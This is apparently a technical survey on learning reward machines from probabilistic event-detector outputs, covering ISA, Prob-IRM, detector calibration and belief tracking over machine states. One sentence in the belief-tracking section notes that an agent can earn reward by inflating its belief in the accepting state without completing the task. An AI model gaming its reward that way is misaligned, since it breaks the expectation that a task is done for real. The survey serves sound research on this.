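# Inferring reward machines from the probabilities reported by event detectors

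## The inference problem: events, outcomes and an unknown machine

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, or episodes, it looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. Standard algorithms assume that the reward at each step depends only on the environment's current state and the action, but many ordinary tasks don't fit this assumption. For example, a delivery robot should be rewarded for arriving at an office only if it picked up the parcel first.

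Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018, handle tasks of this kind. A reward machine is a finite automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them, that reads events as they happen and emits rewards. Its states record progress through the task. A designer who knows the task can write the machine by hand. Otherwise an algorithm has to infer it from episodes, and it needs to know which events occurred in them. Cameras, sensors and classifiers make mistakes when they detect events, but many of them can attach a probability to each one. The inference problem is to find the machine from those probabilities and from how each episode ended.

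### The Coffee task and its machine

The usual test case is OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 by 9 squares on which an agent steps up, down, left or right. Some squares contain a coffee machine, the mail, an office or a fragile decoration, and four others are labeled A to D. In the Coffee task, the agent has to fetch coffee and then reach the office. Stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the episode in failure. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

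A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about an event, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". The labelling function maps each step in the environment to its label, the set of propositions true at that step. A trace is the sequence of labels from one episode. Suppose the agent starts at square (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and walks down two squares to the office. The trace is ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ and the reward is 1. If the agent skips the coffee and walks straight down, the trace is ⟨{}, {}, {office}⟩ and the reward is 0. Both episodes end with the same move, from (4,5) down to (4,4), so the reward depends on what happened earlier in the episode.

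A policy could take the whole history as its input, but histories grow with every step. The machine replaces them with one of four states: u0 (no coffee yet), u1 (coffee in hand), uA (accepting, the task is done) and uR (rejecting, the task has failed for good). Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, give these rules for the Coffee task:

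| State | Condition on the label | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| u0 | coffee and not office | u1 |
| u0 | coffee and office | uA |
| u0 | decoration and not coffee | uR |
| u1 | office | uA |
| u1 | decoration and not office | uR |

If no condition holds, the reward machine stays in its current state, and it never leaves uA or uR. The direct move from u0 to uA covers layouts where the coffee machine and the office share a square. The "not" clauses keep the reward machine deterministic, so no label can lead to two different states. The reward machine passes through u0, u0, u1, u1, u1, uA on the trace with coffee and stays in u0 on the trace without it.

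Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call this object a subgoal automaton. It becomes a reward machine once its transitions have rewards, here 1 for entering uA. Formally, a reward machine consists of a set of states U, a set of propositions P, a transition function from U × 2^P to U (a state and a label determine the next state), a reward for each pair of successive states, and the three special states u0, uA and uR. Pairing the agent's position with the machine's state removes the dependence on history, so ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms work again on these pairs. For example, a step down from (4,5) gives a reward of 1 if the machine is in u1 and 0 if it is in u0.

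### What the learner observes

The learner knows the list of propositions, but not how many states the machine has or what conditions connect them. For each episode, it receives the sequence of detector outputs and the outcome, but never observes the machine's state. A goal trace ended in success, a dead-end trace ended in irrecoverable failure, and an incomplete trace ended in neither, for instance because the agent ran out of time. A candidate machine is valid on a trace if it finishes in uA for a goal trace, uR for a dead-end trace, or any other state for an incomplete trace.

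A solution can exist only if the propositions distinguish any two episodes that have different outcomes. If two such episodes had the same true labels, no automaton over those labels could tell them apart.

### Learning from perfect labels

ISA (Induction of Subgoal Automata), the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, assumes that the labelling function is never wrong. It learns the machine while the agent learns the task:

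1. Start with u0, uA and uR and no moves between them, so that the machine accepts and rejects nothing.
2. After every step, compare the machine's state with the status of the episode. A mismatch makes the trace so far a counterexample: the agent has reached the goal but the machine is not in uA, or the agent has hit a dead end but the machine is not in uR, or the episode is still running and the machine is already in uA or uR.
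3. Add the counterexample to a store and search for a machine that is valid on every trace in the store.
4. If no such machine exists with the current number of states, add one state and search again.

ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, searches for the smallest set of transition rules that classifies every stored trace correctly. Because the search adds states one at a time, the resulting machine has the fewest states possible, given a preset limit on the number of edges between any two of them. The preference for small machines matters because an automaton with a separate state for every sequence seen so far would fit any consistent store of traces but would not help classify a new one.

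The Coffee task shows why a machine can need another state. Suppose the store holds the goal trace ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ and the incomplete traces ⟨{}⟩, ⟨{}, {coffee}⟩ and ⟨{}, {office}⟩. A machine whose only non-final state is u0 must go straight to uA on one of the goal trace's labels: {}, {coffee} or {office}. But each of these labels also occurs in an incomplete trace, which must not reach uA. The search therefore fails, and ISA adds a state u1, which can record that the coffee came first.

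Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that the revisions end if the target machine lies in the search space. Each new machine is valid on all the stored counterexamples, so a machine that has been ruled out can't return, and the search space is finite. Each search can still take a long time, because finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is a well-known hard problem. The time grows with the number of states, the number of propositions and the length of the traces. The experiments used 50 random OfficeWorld layouts and allowed two hours for each search. Agents that learned their machine along the way with ISA ended up performing about as well as agents with a handwritten one, though some took longer to get there.

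### What one wrong label does

A single detector error can force the learner to discard the true machine. Suppose the agent passes location A, fetches coffee and reaches the office, but the coffee detector misses the coffee. Empty labels are commonly removed to shorten traces, so the stored trace is ⟨{A}, {office}⟩, and the outcome is success. The true machine ends in u0 on this trace, so it is no longer valid.

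The replacement machine needs a state that follows A and from which reaching the office leads to success, since earlier incomplete traces show that reaching the office alone is not enough. The existing state u1 cannot be that state. In the OfficeWorld experiments, ISA allowed only one conjunction of conditions between any two states and required at least one proposition in it to be true. No such conjunction holds for both {coffee} and {A}, so ISA adds a fifth state. The enlarged machine rewards the agent for walking from A to the office without coffee.

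An agent trained on that machine will eventually do this. Every detector now works, the trace is again ⟨{A}, {office}⟩, and the episode has not ended. The store therefore contains the same sequence of labels with two different outcomes. A deterministic machine always finishes in the same state for the same sequence, so no machine of any size is valid on both. When a search fails, ISA adds a state and tries again, so here it repeats this until it reaches the time limit.

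Such errors are hard to avoid even with accurate detectors. With eight propositions and an episode of twenty steps, the detectors produce 160 labels. If each label is correct with probability 99% and the errors are independent, all 160 are correct in only about one episode in five.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) therefore drop the counterexample rule when labels are noisy. A mismatch no longer proves that the machine is wrong, and a learner that has to explain every trace will fit its machine to the sensor errors. They also ran ISA on three OfficeWorld tasks in which only the sensors for the first required events were noisy. ISA did well with perfect sensors and substantially worse with imperfect ones, and under noise it failed to converge on the longest task, visiting A, B, C and D in order. However, ISA used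 the faulty labels both to learn its machine and to track the machine's state while the agent acted, so we cannot tell from the learning curves how much of the drop in performance came from a wrong machine.

### Hard and soft labels

ISA uses hard labels, which mark each proposition as true or false. A soft label instead keeps the detector's output as a probability that the proposition is true. In a worked example from Parac and colleagues, the coffee sensor fires and the resulting soft label for coffee is 0.65, which accounts for both the sensor's error rates and the scarcity of coffee machines on the grid. Thresholding turns soft labels into hard ones by counting a proposition as true when its probability is above a fixed value. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 gives the label {coffee} and a threshold of 0.7 gives {}. Either way, the learner loses the information that this detection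 was much less certain than one at 0.99.

The sequence of soft labels from one episode is a soft trace (a "noisy trace" in the papers). Soft traces can avoid the contradiction between the two visits to A. If the detector gave coffee a probability of 0.2 at the step where it missed the cup, the true machine still has some chance of having reached uA, and the learner can keep it with a modest penalty. The learner can then score each machine by how probable its agreement with the outcomes is, instead of requiring it to fit every trace.

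The machine is deterministic, and the only uncertainty is in the labels, which leave doubt about which events it read. Machines that emit random rewards or move randomly between states pose separate problems, for which other methods exist.

### Recovering the machine and earning reward

Structure recovery means finding a machine that gives the same verdict (accept, reject or neither) as the true one on every event sequence the environment can produce. The two machines can have different transitions. In Parac and colleagues' version of the Coffee machine, a decoration always leads to uR, even if the label also contains coffee, whereas in the table above such a label leads to u1. Decorations never share a square with anything else in these layouts, so the label never occurs and the machines are equivalent.

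Whether a machine is valid depends on the environment. In a building where the only way to the office runs past the coffee machine, the smallest valid reward machine has a single condition, office, and leaves out coffee. It is right about every sequence that this building can produce but can be wrong in a building with a different layout. That is one reason why Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had ISA learn from many layouts together. Even so, a machine can be valid on every trace so far and wrong on one that the agent has yet to meet. For example, if coffee and office never coincided in the episodes, a machine can fit the data without the direct transition from u0 to uA.

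A trained policy can earn a high return (total reward) with an incorrect machine, or a mediocre one with the correct machine. When Parac and colleagues made the coffee, office and decoration sensors all noisy, agents with a machine learned by their method Prob-IRM, which fits machines to label sequences sampled from the probabilities, outperformed agents that had the correct handwritten machine. With the correct machine, small chances of a false coffee and a false office detection added up over an episode until the system wrongly treated the task as finished. This took longer with the learned machine. In another experiment, which used simple trained classifiers as detectors, even agents with the correct machine reached only mediocre returns. Return is weak evidence about the machine alone because it also depends on how well the machine's state is tracked and how well the policy is trained.

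### The certain outcome

This line of work treats the outcome as known, even when the labels are doubtful. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, assume that the learner knows with certainty whether an episode ended in success, failure or neither, and the group's 2026 paper keeps the assumption. Parać and colleagues defend it for cases where a supervisor, such as a person, can accurately judge whether the task is complete.

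Inference depends heavily on knowing the outcome with certainty, because the outcome is the one observation that does not pass through the detectors. Suppose the coffee detector never reports more than 0.3 during an episode and the episode ends in success at the office. If the true machine requires coffee, the success is evidence that the agent did fetch it and that the detector's probability was too low. If the machine does not require coffee, 0.3 may be about right. One episode cannot settle whether the machine requires coffee, but many can, because under a machine that does, visits to the office should succeed more often when the coffee probability was high. If the outcomes were also uncertain, every mismatch would have a third possible explanation, and the learner would have no reliable observation with which to judge the other two.

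The assumption also yields more than one fact per episode. If an episode is still running after ten steps, the agent had neither succeeded nor failed at any of them, so each shorter sequence from the start (a prefix) counts as an incomplete trace. Parac and colleagues give their learner these prefixes as extra examples, partly to keep it from learning machines that accept too many traces.

The assumption is mild when a simulator or a human observer determines the outcome. It is much harder to accept when a classifier judges success from the same camera images that the event detectors use, because the classifier's errors would then tend to coincide with the detectors' errors.

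## Getting usable probabilities from detectors

The learner gets reliable episode outcomes, but it depends on detectors for the events along the way and needs a probability for each proposition at each step. Few detectors report probabilities that can be used without adjustment. Their makers usually know how often a detector is right overall, but that rate can be far from the probability that a particular detection is right.

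### From a reading to a probability

Take a sensor that either fires or stays silent. Its sensitivity is the probability that it fires when the proposition is true, and its specificity is the probability that it stays silent when the proposition is false. The prior is the probability that the proposition is true before anyone looks at the sensor. Bayes' rule combines the three into the posterior, the probability that the proposition is true given that the sensor fired:

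posterior = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior))

For a silent sensor, 1 − sensitivity replaces sensitivity, and specificity replaces 1 − specificity.

In the example by Parac and colleagues, this formula gives coffee a soft label of 0.65 when the sensor fires. Two of the 108 squares hold a coffee machine, so the prior is 2/108, and the sensor's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.99. If an agent divided 10,800 steps equally among the squares, it would be at a coffee machine on 200 of them, and the sensor would fire on 198 of those. On the other 10,600 steps, the sensor would fire by mistake 106 times. So 198 of the 304 detections, or 65%, would be real. When the sensor does not fire, the probability of coffee is 0.0002.

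The same calculation is shorter in odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false). The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which for a detection is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Here the prior odds are 1/53 and the likelihood ratio is 99, so the posterior odds are 1.87. For the office, which occupies one square, the same sensor gives posterior odds of 99/107, or a probability of 0.48. A sensor that is right 99% of the time can therefore produce detections that are more often false than true, and a threshold of 0.5 would discard them all.

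Running the formula backwards gives the quality a coffee sensor needs for its detections to reach a given reliability:

| Probability that a coffee detection is real | Sensitivity and specificity needed | False detections in 500 steps away from coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.981 | 9.3 |
| 0.65 | 0.990 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.995 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 1.0 |

The papers use "sensor confidence" in two senses. Parać and colleagues (2024) used it for the sensitivity and specificity, which they set to give a posterior of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. The 2026 paper uses it for the posterior itself, although it also calls this value accuracy and describes 0.8 as a 20% error rate. Only the posterior fits the results. At a sensor confidence of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 kept the detections and a threshold of 0.9 rejected all of them, so their probabilities must have been between 0.7 and 0.9. Sensors with a sensitivity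 and specificity of 0.8 would have given coffee a posterior of only 0.07.

The 20% is therefore the share of detections that are false. A coffee sensor at this setting is wrong on about 0.5% of steps and misses only one in 213 visits to the coffee machine. Nearly all the noise comes from false alarms, so we can learn little from these experiments about detectors that often miss events.

### Binary and graded detectors

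A sensor with fixed error rates can produce only two probabilities, one for each reading. For the coffee sensor with 0.99 they are 0.65 and 0.0002. The soft label therefore carries no more information about a particular step than the hard label does. For example, a detection at the coffee machine and a false alarm in an empty corridor both get 0.65. The soft label does show how much weight to give the sensor's detections in general, but a learner that received hard labels, error rates and priors would have the same information.

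A classifier with graded scores might give 0.97 to a clear view of the coffee machine and 0.55 to one half hidden by a door. Thresholding at 0.5 would erase that difference. Any advantage of soft labels over thresholded ones should be larger with detectors like this, but most of the OfficeWorld experiments use binary sensors.

In one experiment, Parac and colleagues replaced the sensors with linear classifiers trained on observations and true labels from 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are real) and recall (another name for sensitivity), was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. F1 is calculated from yes-or-no labels, so it doesn't measure whether events that a classifier scores at 0.7 happen 70% of the time.

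Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can act as detectors without any training on the task. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, gave Google's Gemma-4-31B the frames of recorded episodes and asked, for one proposition at a time, in which frames it was true. The answers are yes or no, so a model used in this way is a binary detector, however capable it is. Parac and Ardon compared the answers with the true labels and found that reliability varied enormously between propositions, here in a world of colored shapes (GeoGrid) and a simulated robot workspace (OGBench-Scene):

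| Proposition | Frames where it is true | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a red object (GeoGrid) | 5.5% | 94.0% | 98.9% |
| Cube inside the drawer (OGBench-Scene) | 17.0% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drawer open (OGBench-Scene) | 31.9% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Window fully open (OGBench-Scene) | 36.1% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

Precision is the posterior probability of an event after a detection, given how often the event occurs in that dataset. When the model reports an open window, the probability that the window is open rises from 36% to only 43%. When it reports that the window is not open, the probability falls to about 33%. The model was right about the window in 59% of frames, whereas always answering "not open" would have been right in 64%. A hard label from this detector is close to worthless, but with a probability of 0.43 the learner can at least take that into account.

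### Measuring and correcting calibration

A detector is calibrated if the events it reports with probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. The posterior from Bayes' rule is calibrated when the sensitivity, specificity and prior are correct. Graded classifiers are not guaranteed to be calibrated, and neural networks in particular are often overconfident.

Engineers usually check a detector's calibration with a reliability diagram. They collect predictions for which the true answer is known, sort them into bins by predicted probability, and plot how often the event happened in each bin against the bin's average prediction. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident detector's points fall below it at high probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average absolute gap between prediction and frequency across bins,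 weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

For rare events, this average can be misleading. Suppose coffee is present on 9 of the 900 steps where a detector reports a probability of about 0.01, 24 of the 60 steps where it reports 0.60, and 32 of the 40 steps where it reports 0.95. The ECE is 0.06 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.018, which looks excellent. But on the 100 steps with high reported probabilities, the average gap is 0.18. These steps move the reward machine, so detectors for rare events need a separate check on them.

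*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) uses three versions of the measure. Top-label calibration checks only the probability of the class that the classifier ranks first, class-wise calibration checks the probability of each class, and canonical calibration checks the whole set of probabilities together. A reward-machine learner uses the probability of every proposition, including the unlikely ones, so a good top-label score isn't enough. A calibrated detector can also be useless. If an agent visits all squares equally, a detector that gives coffee a probability of 2/108 on every square would be perfectly calibrated, but its output would give the learner no information about which squares have coffee.

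Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct a detector's probabilities. A classifier computes a score called a logit, which for a yes-or-no event is the logarithm of the odds, and converts it into a probability. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, chosen so that the resulting probabilities best fit a held-out set of labeled examples. A T above 1 moves the probabilities towards 0.5, so with T = 2, 0.95 becomes 0.81. The order of the predictions doesn't change, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives figures for four standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Temperature scaling reduced their ECE from between 3.5% and 4.6% to between 1.1% and 1.8%. These test images came from the same source as the training images, which is not the case for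 an agent in training.

### Why calibration drifts during training

A detector is calibrated for a particular mix of situations, and reinforcement learning keeps changing that mix. As the policy improves, the agent goes to different places, which changes how often events occur and the inputs the detectors receive.

The prior of 2/108 describes an agent that is equally likely to be on any square. But an agent that has learned the Coffee task may need only five labels to finish, and coffee is present in one of them. With a prior of 1/5, the same detection from the same sensor has a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.65. As long as the sensor's error rates stay the same, the learner can correct for this without any new labels:

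new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

In the example, this gives odds of 1.87 × (1/4) / (1/53) = 24.8, or a probability of 0.96. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it multiplies every logit by a constant, whereas a change of prior adds a constant to every logit.

The learner can estimate the new prior from how often the sensor fires:

prior = (firing rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

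If the sensor with 0.99 sensitivity and specificity fires on 20.6% of steps, the formula gives a prior of 0.2. For rare events, a small error in the assumed specificity can distort the estimate substantially. If the true specificity is 0.98, the sensor fires on 3.8% of an untrained agent's steps, and a learner that assumes 0.99 gets a prior of 0.029 instead of the true 0.0185.

Prob-IRM does not adjust for drift. Parac and colleagues set the priors from how often propositions occur in the environment and note that they don't update the sensor model as new information arrives. The method stores traces from different stages of training, so the same prior applies to all of them. A learner that stored the raw readings could recompute the probabilities whenever the prior changed. It could also use different priors for different squares of the grid, since repeated visits to a square provide evidence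 about what is there.

Changes in the images are harder to deal with because they alter the error rates. The linear classifiers in the OfficeWorld experiment learned from random episodes, but a trained agent's path differs from a random walk, so the classifiers' probabilities may be better calibrated at the start of the agent's training than at the end. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration gets worse under such shifts even where accuracy partly holds up, so a detector that still seems to work can be reporting the wrong probabilities.

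A temperature fitted beforehand does little to keep probabilities calibrated when the inputs change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image classifiers, fitted the temperature on clear images and then added artificial clouds. In one case the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. An output layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but none of the three methods in the study fully solved the problem.

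*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared calibration methods on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts. Methods designed for shift were not necessarily much better than simpler ones, and improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar images. Methods that also used a small number of images unrelated to the task were the most robust to shift. Importance weighting, another approach, gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new images. *Expectation Consistency Loss* includes one such method in its comparison.

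All of this evidence comes from image classification, where the shift happens once. An agent's policy changes many times, and the reward machine it learns influences where it goes next. If someone is available to label some images from each new policy, the obvious remedy is to recalibrate on them.

### Posteriors and likelihoods

The sensor's 0.99 is a likelihood, the probability of the reading given the event. The 0.65 is a posterior, the probability of the event given the reading. Learning methods use both, and confusing them causes large errors.

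Prob-IRM works with posteriors, which already contain the prior. RM-VLM starts from likelihoods calculated from the detector's measured error rates and multiplies them by an explicit prior over labels, which can depend on the machine's state. Passing the posterior of 0.65 to such a method as a likelihood would apply the prior twice, reducing the odds of coffee from 1.87 to 1.87/53 and the probability to 0.03. The opposite mistake is to treat the 0.99 as a posterior, which leaves out the prior.

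A calibrated classifier's score is a posterior whose prior is the frequency of the event in the data used to train or calibrate it, so it is a mistake to treat the score as a neutral measure of evidence. Suppose half the images in that data showed a coffee machine and the classifier gives a new image a score of 0.9. The posterior odds are 9 and the prior odds were 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. On the OfficeWorld grid, where the prior odds are 1/53, the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of only 0.15.

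Parac and Ardon's experiments show how much a poor prior can hurt performance. They flipped each true label in GeoGrid with a fixed probability and gave agents the correct machine for a task that required visiting six objects in a set order of colors. With 2% of labels flipped, agents succeeded in 79% of episodes when they used a prior matched to the environment and in 55% when they trusted the hard labels. Agents that used probabilities with a flat prior, which favors no label over any other, never succeeded.

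Parac and Ardon blame the flat prior for spreading the belief across the machine's states. Under a flat prior, each time the detector reports no event, there is still a 2% chance that the event happened. Over 47 steps, the average episode length in their GeoGrid dataset, the chance of at least one missed event reaches 61%. If the prior instead matches the true frequency of red objects, the chance is about 0.1% per step and 5% over the episode. Soft labels can therefore do worse than hard ones if the prior is wrong.

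Assuming the wrong error rate usually mattered less. When the true flip rate was 2%, assuming half or twice that rate barely changed success. When it was 5%, assuming half the rate did no harm, but assuming twice the rate reduced success from 52% to zero. These agents already had the right machine, so the tests measure how wrong probabilities affect tracking and policy training. The effect on inferring a machine could be larger or smaller.

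### The independence assumption

Most methods calculate the probability of a whole label by multiplying the probabilities of the individual propositions. Parac and colleagues assume that the propositions are independent given the sensor readings, and that each proposition's probability depends only on its own sensor.

In OfficeWorld, this fails when the coffee and office sensors fire at the same step. With sensors of 0.99, the product gives the label {coffee, office} a probability of 0.65 × 0.48 = 0.31, and this label takes the Coffee task's reward machine straight from u0 to uA. On a map where the coffee machine and the office are on different squares, the correct probability is zero. Calibrating each sensor better would not help, because 0.65 and 0.48 are each correct on their own.

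In GeoGrid, one sensor's reading can be evidence about another proposition. Each of the six objects has both a color and a shape, so an agent standing on something red must also be standing on a circle or a triangle. Parac and Ardon work through an example in which each detector fires with probability 0.9 when its proposition is true and 0.05 when it is false. Suppose only the "red" detector fires. Considered alone, this reading gives red a probability of 0.37. But if the agent were on a red object, the detector for its shape would probably have fired too. When the prior rules out colors without shapes, the probability of red falls to 0.06. If the "circle" detector also fires, the probability of red rises to 0.84. A method that treats the propositions as independent would give 0.37 in both cases.

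The remedy is a prior over whole labels, which someone has to specify. Five propositions allow 32 labels and eight allow 256, though most are usually impossible. Parac and Ardon had a language model derive the prior from a description of the environment, and the derived prior matched an expert's in 119 of 120 attempts, with one numerical parameter set to fit the expert's. Such a prior handles dependence between propositions at the same step, but dependence between steps needs separate treatment. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) shows that a method that treats successive readings as independent can go wrong even with ideal probabilities.

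## Tracking a belief over the machine's states

With hard labels, following a reward machine through an episode takes one lookup per step. Soft labels allow many label sequences, which may leave the machine in different states. A machine-state belief gives each state a probability. An agent that can't observe the machine's state bases its actions on this belief instead. A learner that compares candidate machines also needs to compute the belief for each candidate, to find the probability that it finished an episode in uA, in uR or in neither.

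### Independent belief updating

The usual update starts with a belief of 1 in u0 and applies one rule at every step:

new belief in u′ = sum of (old belief in u) × (probability of label L), over all pairs of u and L for which the machine moves from u to u′

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this independent belief updating because it treats the soft labels of different steps as independent. The probability of a whole label is the product of p for each proposition in the label and 1 − p for each proposition outside it, where p is the proposition's probability. The machine is deterministic, so each state and label together lead to exactly one next state, and the new beliefs add up to 1 without rescaling.

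Parac and colleagues work the update through on the Coffee machine. The agent starts at (4,6), where neither sensor fires, and steps left to (3,6), where the coffee sensor fires. With the 0.99 sensors, coffee has a probability of 0.0002 at the first step and 0.6513 at the second. The office has a probability of 0.0001 at both, and there are no decorations. After the first step, the belief is 0.9998 in u0 and 0.0002 in u1. At the second step, four labels are possible:

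| Label | Probability | Machine moves from u0 to | Machine moves from u1 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} | 0.34867 | u0 | u1 |
| {coffee} | 0.65123 | u1 | u1 |
| {office} | 0.00003 | u0 | uA |
| {coffee, office} | 0.00007 | uA | uA |

A single detection raises the belief in u1, "coffee fetched", from 0.0002 to 0.9998 × 0.65123 + 0.0002 × (0.34867 + 0.65123) = 0.6513. The belief in u0 falls to 0.3486, and the belief in uA is about 0.0001.

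Suppose the agent then walks to the office and the office sensor fires, giving the office a probability of 0.48. The belief in uA becomes roughly 0.65 × 0.48 = 0.31. Both detections were correct and the agent has completed the task, yet under this belief "not finished" is still more than twice as likely as "finished". Each detection is uncertain, and the uncertainty compounds when a task requires several events.

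### Summing over edges instead of labels

The sum covers all 2^n labels that n propositions allow. With OfficeWorld's 256 labels, a four-state machine needs 1,024 terms per step. Twenty propositions would give more than a million labels. An agent computes this sum once per step for one machine, but a learner has to repeat it for every candidate machine at every step of every stored trace.

Most of the terms are unnecessary. The update only needs to know, for each pair of states, the total probability of the labels that move the machine from one to the other. An edge formula mentions few propositions, and the probabilities of all the others add up to 1. If c, o and d are the probabilities of coffee, office and decoration at the current step, the Coffee machine's edges have these probabilities:

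| Edge | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| u0 to u1 | coffee and not office | c(1 − o) |
| u0 to uA | coffee and office | co |
| u0 to uR | decoration and not coffee | d(1 − c) |
| u1 to uA | office | o |
| u1 to uR | decoration and not office | d(1 − o) |

The probability of staying in a state is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of its outgoing edges. Five short products replace the sum over 256 labels, and the mail and the locations A to D don't affect the result. These probabilities form a matrix with one row for each old state and one column for each new state, and the update multiplies the belief by this matrix. Methods that train an automaton by gradient descent use the same recursion but adjust the machine's transitions during training.

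This works directly when each edge condition is a single conjunction. When two edges connect the same pair of states, their conditions can overlap, and adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice. For "coffee or mail", the correct probability is c + m − cm. A formula with many overlapping alternatives can make the calculation exponential again. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the propositions are independent at each step. Otherwise, the calculation has to go through whole labels again, but only the possible ones, which are 7 of the 32 in GeoGrid.

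### When the same evidence counts several times

Suppose the agent stays at the square where the coffee sensor fired, and the sensor fires again on each of the next two steps. Independent updating moves 65% of the remaining belief in u0 to u1 each time, so the belief in u1 rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. In general, k detections, each with probability p, give a belief of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

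The correct belief depends on whether the sensor's errors repeat from step to step. If something about the square triggers the sensor, such as a vending machine that looks like a coffee machine, the error repeats for as long as the agent stays there. The second and third detections then provide no new evidence, and the belief should remain at 0.65. If the sensor makes a fresh error at each step, three detections in a row raise the odds to 99³/53, or about 18,000 to 1, and the belief should be above 0.9999. Independent updating gives 0.96, which is wrong in both cases. It would be correct only if the coffee machine appeared and disappeared at random between steps. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* credits the update partly to 2011 work by Ding and colleagues on planning robot motion, which assumed that each place has its propositions at random, independently every time.

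Repetition also matters when the sensor never fires. When the coffee sensor is silent, there is still a probability of 0.0002 that the agent is at a coffee machine. Over 500 silent steps, the update raises the belief that the agent has visited one to 1 − 0.9998^500 = 0.095, or about 10%. Part of this may be justified if the agent kept moving to new squares, because the sensor misses one visit in a hundred. If the agent spent all 500 steps in one corridor square, the sensor could have missed a coffee machine only in that square, so the belief should be no higher than 0.0002.

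The update also can't correct a false detection. The Coffee machine has no edge from u1 back to u0, so belief that has reached u1 never returns to u0. Suppose the sensor fires once and then stays silent for ten steps while the agent remains in the same square. If the sensor's errors are independent across steps, the detection was almost certainly false, but the belief in u1 remains at 0.65.

These errors affect both uses of the belief. Parac and colleagues reward the agent with the change in its belief in uA minus the change in its belief in uR. The rewards of an episode therefore add up to the final belief in uA minus the final belief in uR, apart from the tiny belief at the first step, so an agent can earn reward by inflating the belief without completing the task. (They also add a shaping reward for getting closer to uA in the machine.)

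Inflated beliefs lower the likelihood that a learner computes for the true machine. Suppose a false coffee detection repeats for three steps. The agent then reaches the office, which a perfect office detector confirms, and the episode doesn't end. The true machine gives this outcome a probability of 0.35 if the belief that the agent has coffee is 0.65, but only 0.04, about an eighth of what it should be, if that belief is inflated to 0.96.

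### Gold Mining and three ways of tracking

Li and colleagues developed this analysis in the 2022 workshop paper *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* and their 2024 paper. Their running example, Gold Mining, is a small grid on which a robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. The reward machine has a state for "no gold yet", one for "gold obtained" and a final state that it enters at the depot. The reward is 1 if the robot arrives with gold and 0 otherwise. The robot always knows where it is, but it can't tell gold from iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like it. Four cells in the rightmost column contain gold, and the robot assigns each a 0.8 probability of containing gold. Two cells nearer the depot contain pyrite, and the robot assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3.

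They compare three ways of tracking the machine's state:

- **Naive tracking** thresholds the probabilities and follows the machine as if the resulting hard labels were true. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot makes only one mistake on the whole grid, the pyrite cell at 0.6. After digging there, however, it is certain that it has gold. The machine doesn't return to "no gold yet", so the error remains for the rest of the episode.
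- **Independent belief updating** uses the probabilities. Digging once in the cell at 0.3 gives a belief of 0.3 in "gold obtained", digging twice gives 0.51 and digging seven times gives 0.92. The correct value is 0.3 however often the robot digs, since either every dig in that cell produces gold or none does.
- **Temporal dependency modelling** skips the labels and predicts the belief over machine states directly from everything the agent has observed and done. The predictor is normally a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step. In Gold Mining, a simple rule replaces the network: update the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell.

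The 2022 paper called the rule for first visits Belief Updating+ and tested it with errors in the probabilities of gold that ranged from zero to above a reference level. With perfect probabilities, all the methods did about equally well. Thresholding coped with small errors but failed as soon as an error pushed any cell's probability across the threshold. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the agents dug repeatedly in one cell. Belief Updating+ was much more robust.

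The same rule would work in OfficeWorld, where the agent knows its square. It could combine all readings from a square into one probability that the square has a coffee machine, and count that probability once. With camera images, someone first has to decide which frames show the same situation. Li and colleagues point out that the rule does not extend to environments with infinitely many states, where similar but not identical states can share an error.

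### What an ideal detector could achieve

Li and colleagues also examine whether the three methods would work with the best possible detector. They call a method consistent if some detector, which may use the whole history of the episode, would let it always produce the correct belief. The correct belief is the probability of each machine state given everything the agent has observed and done.

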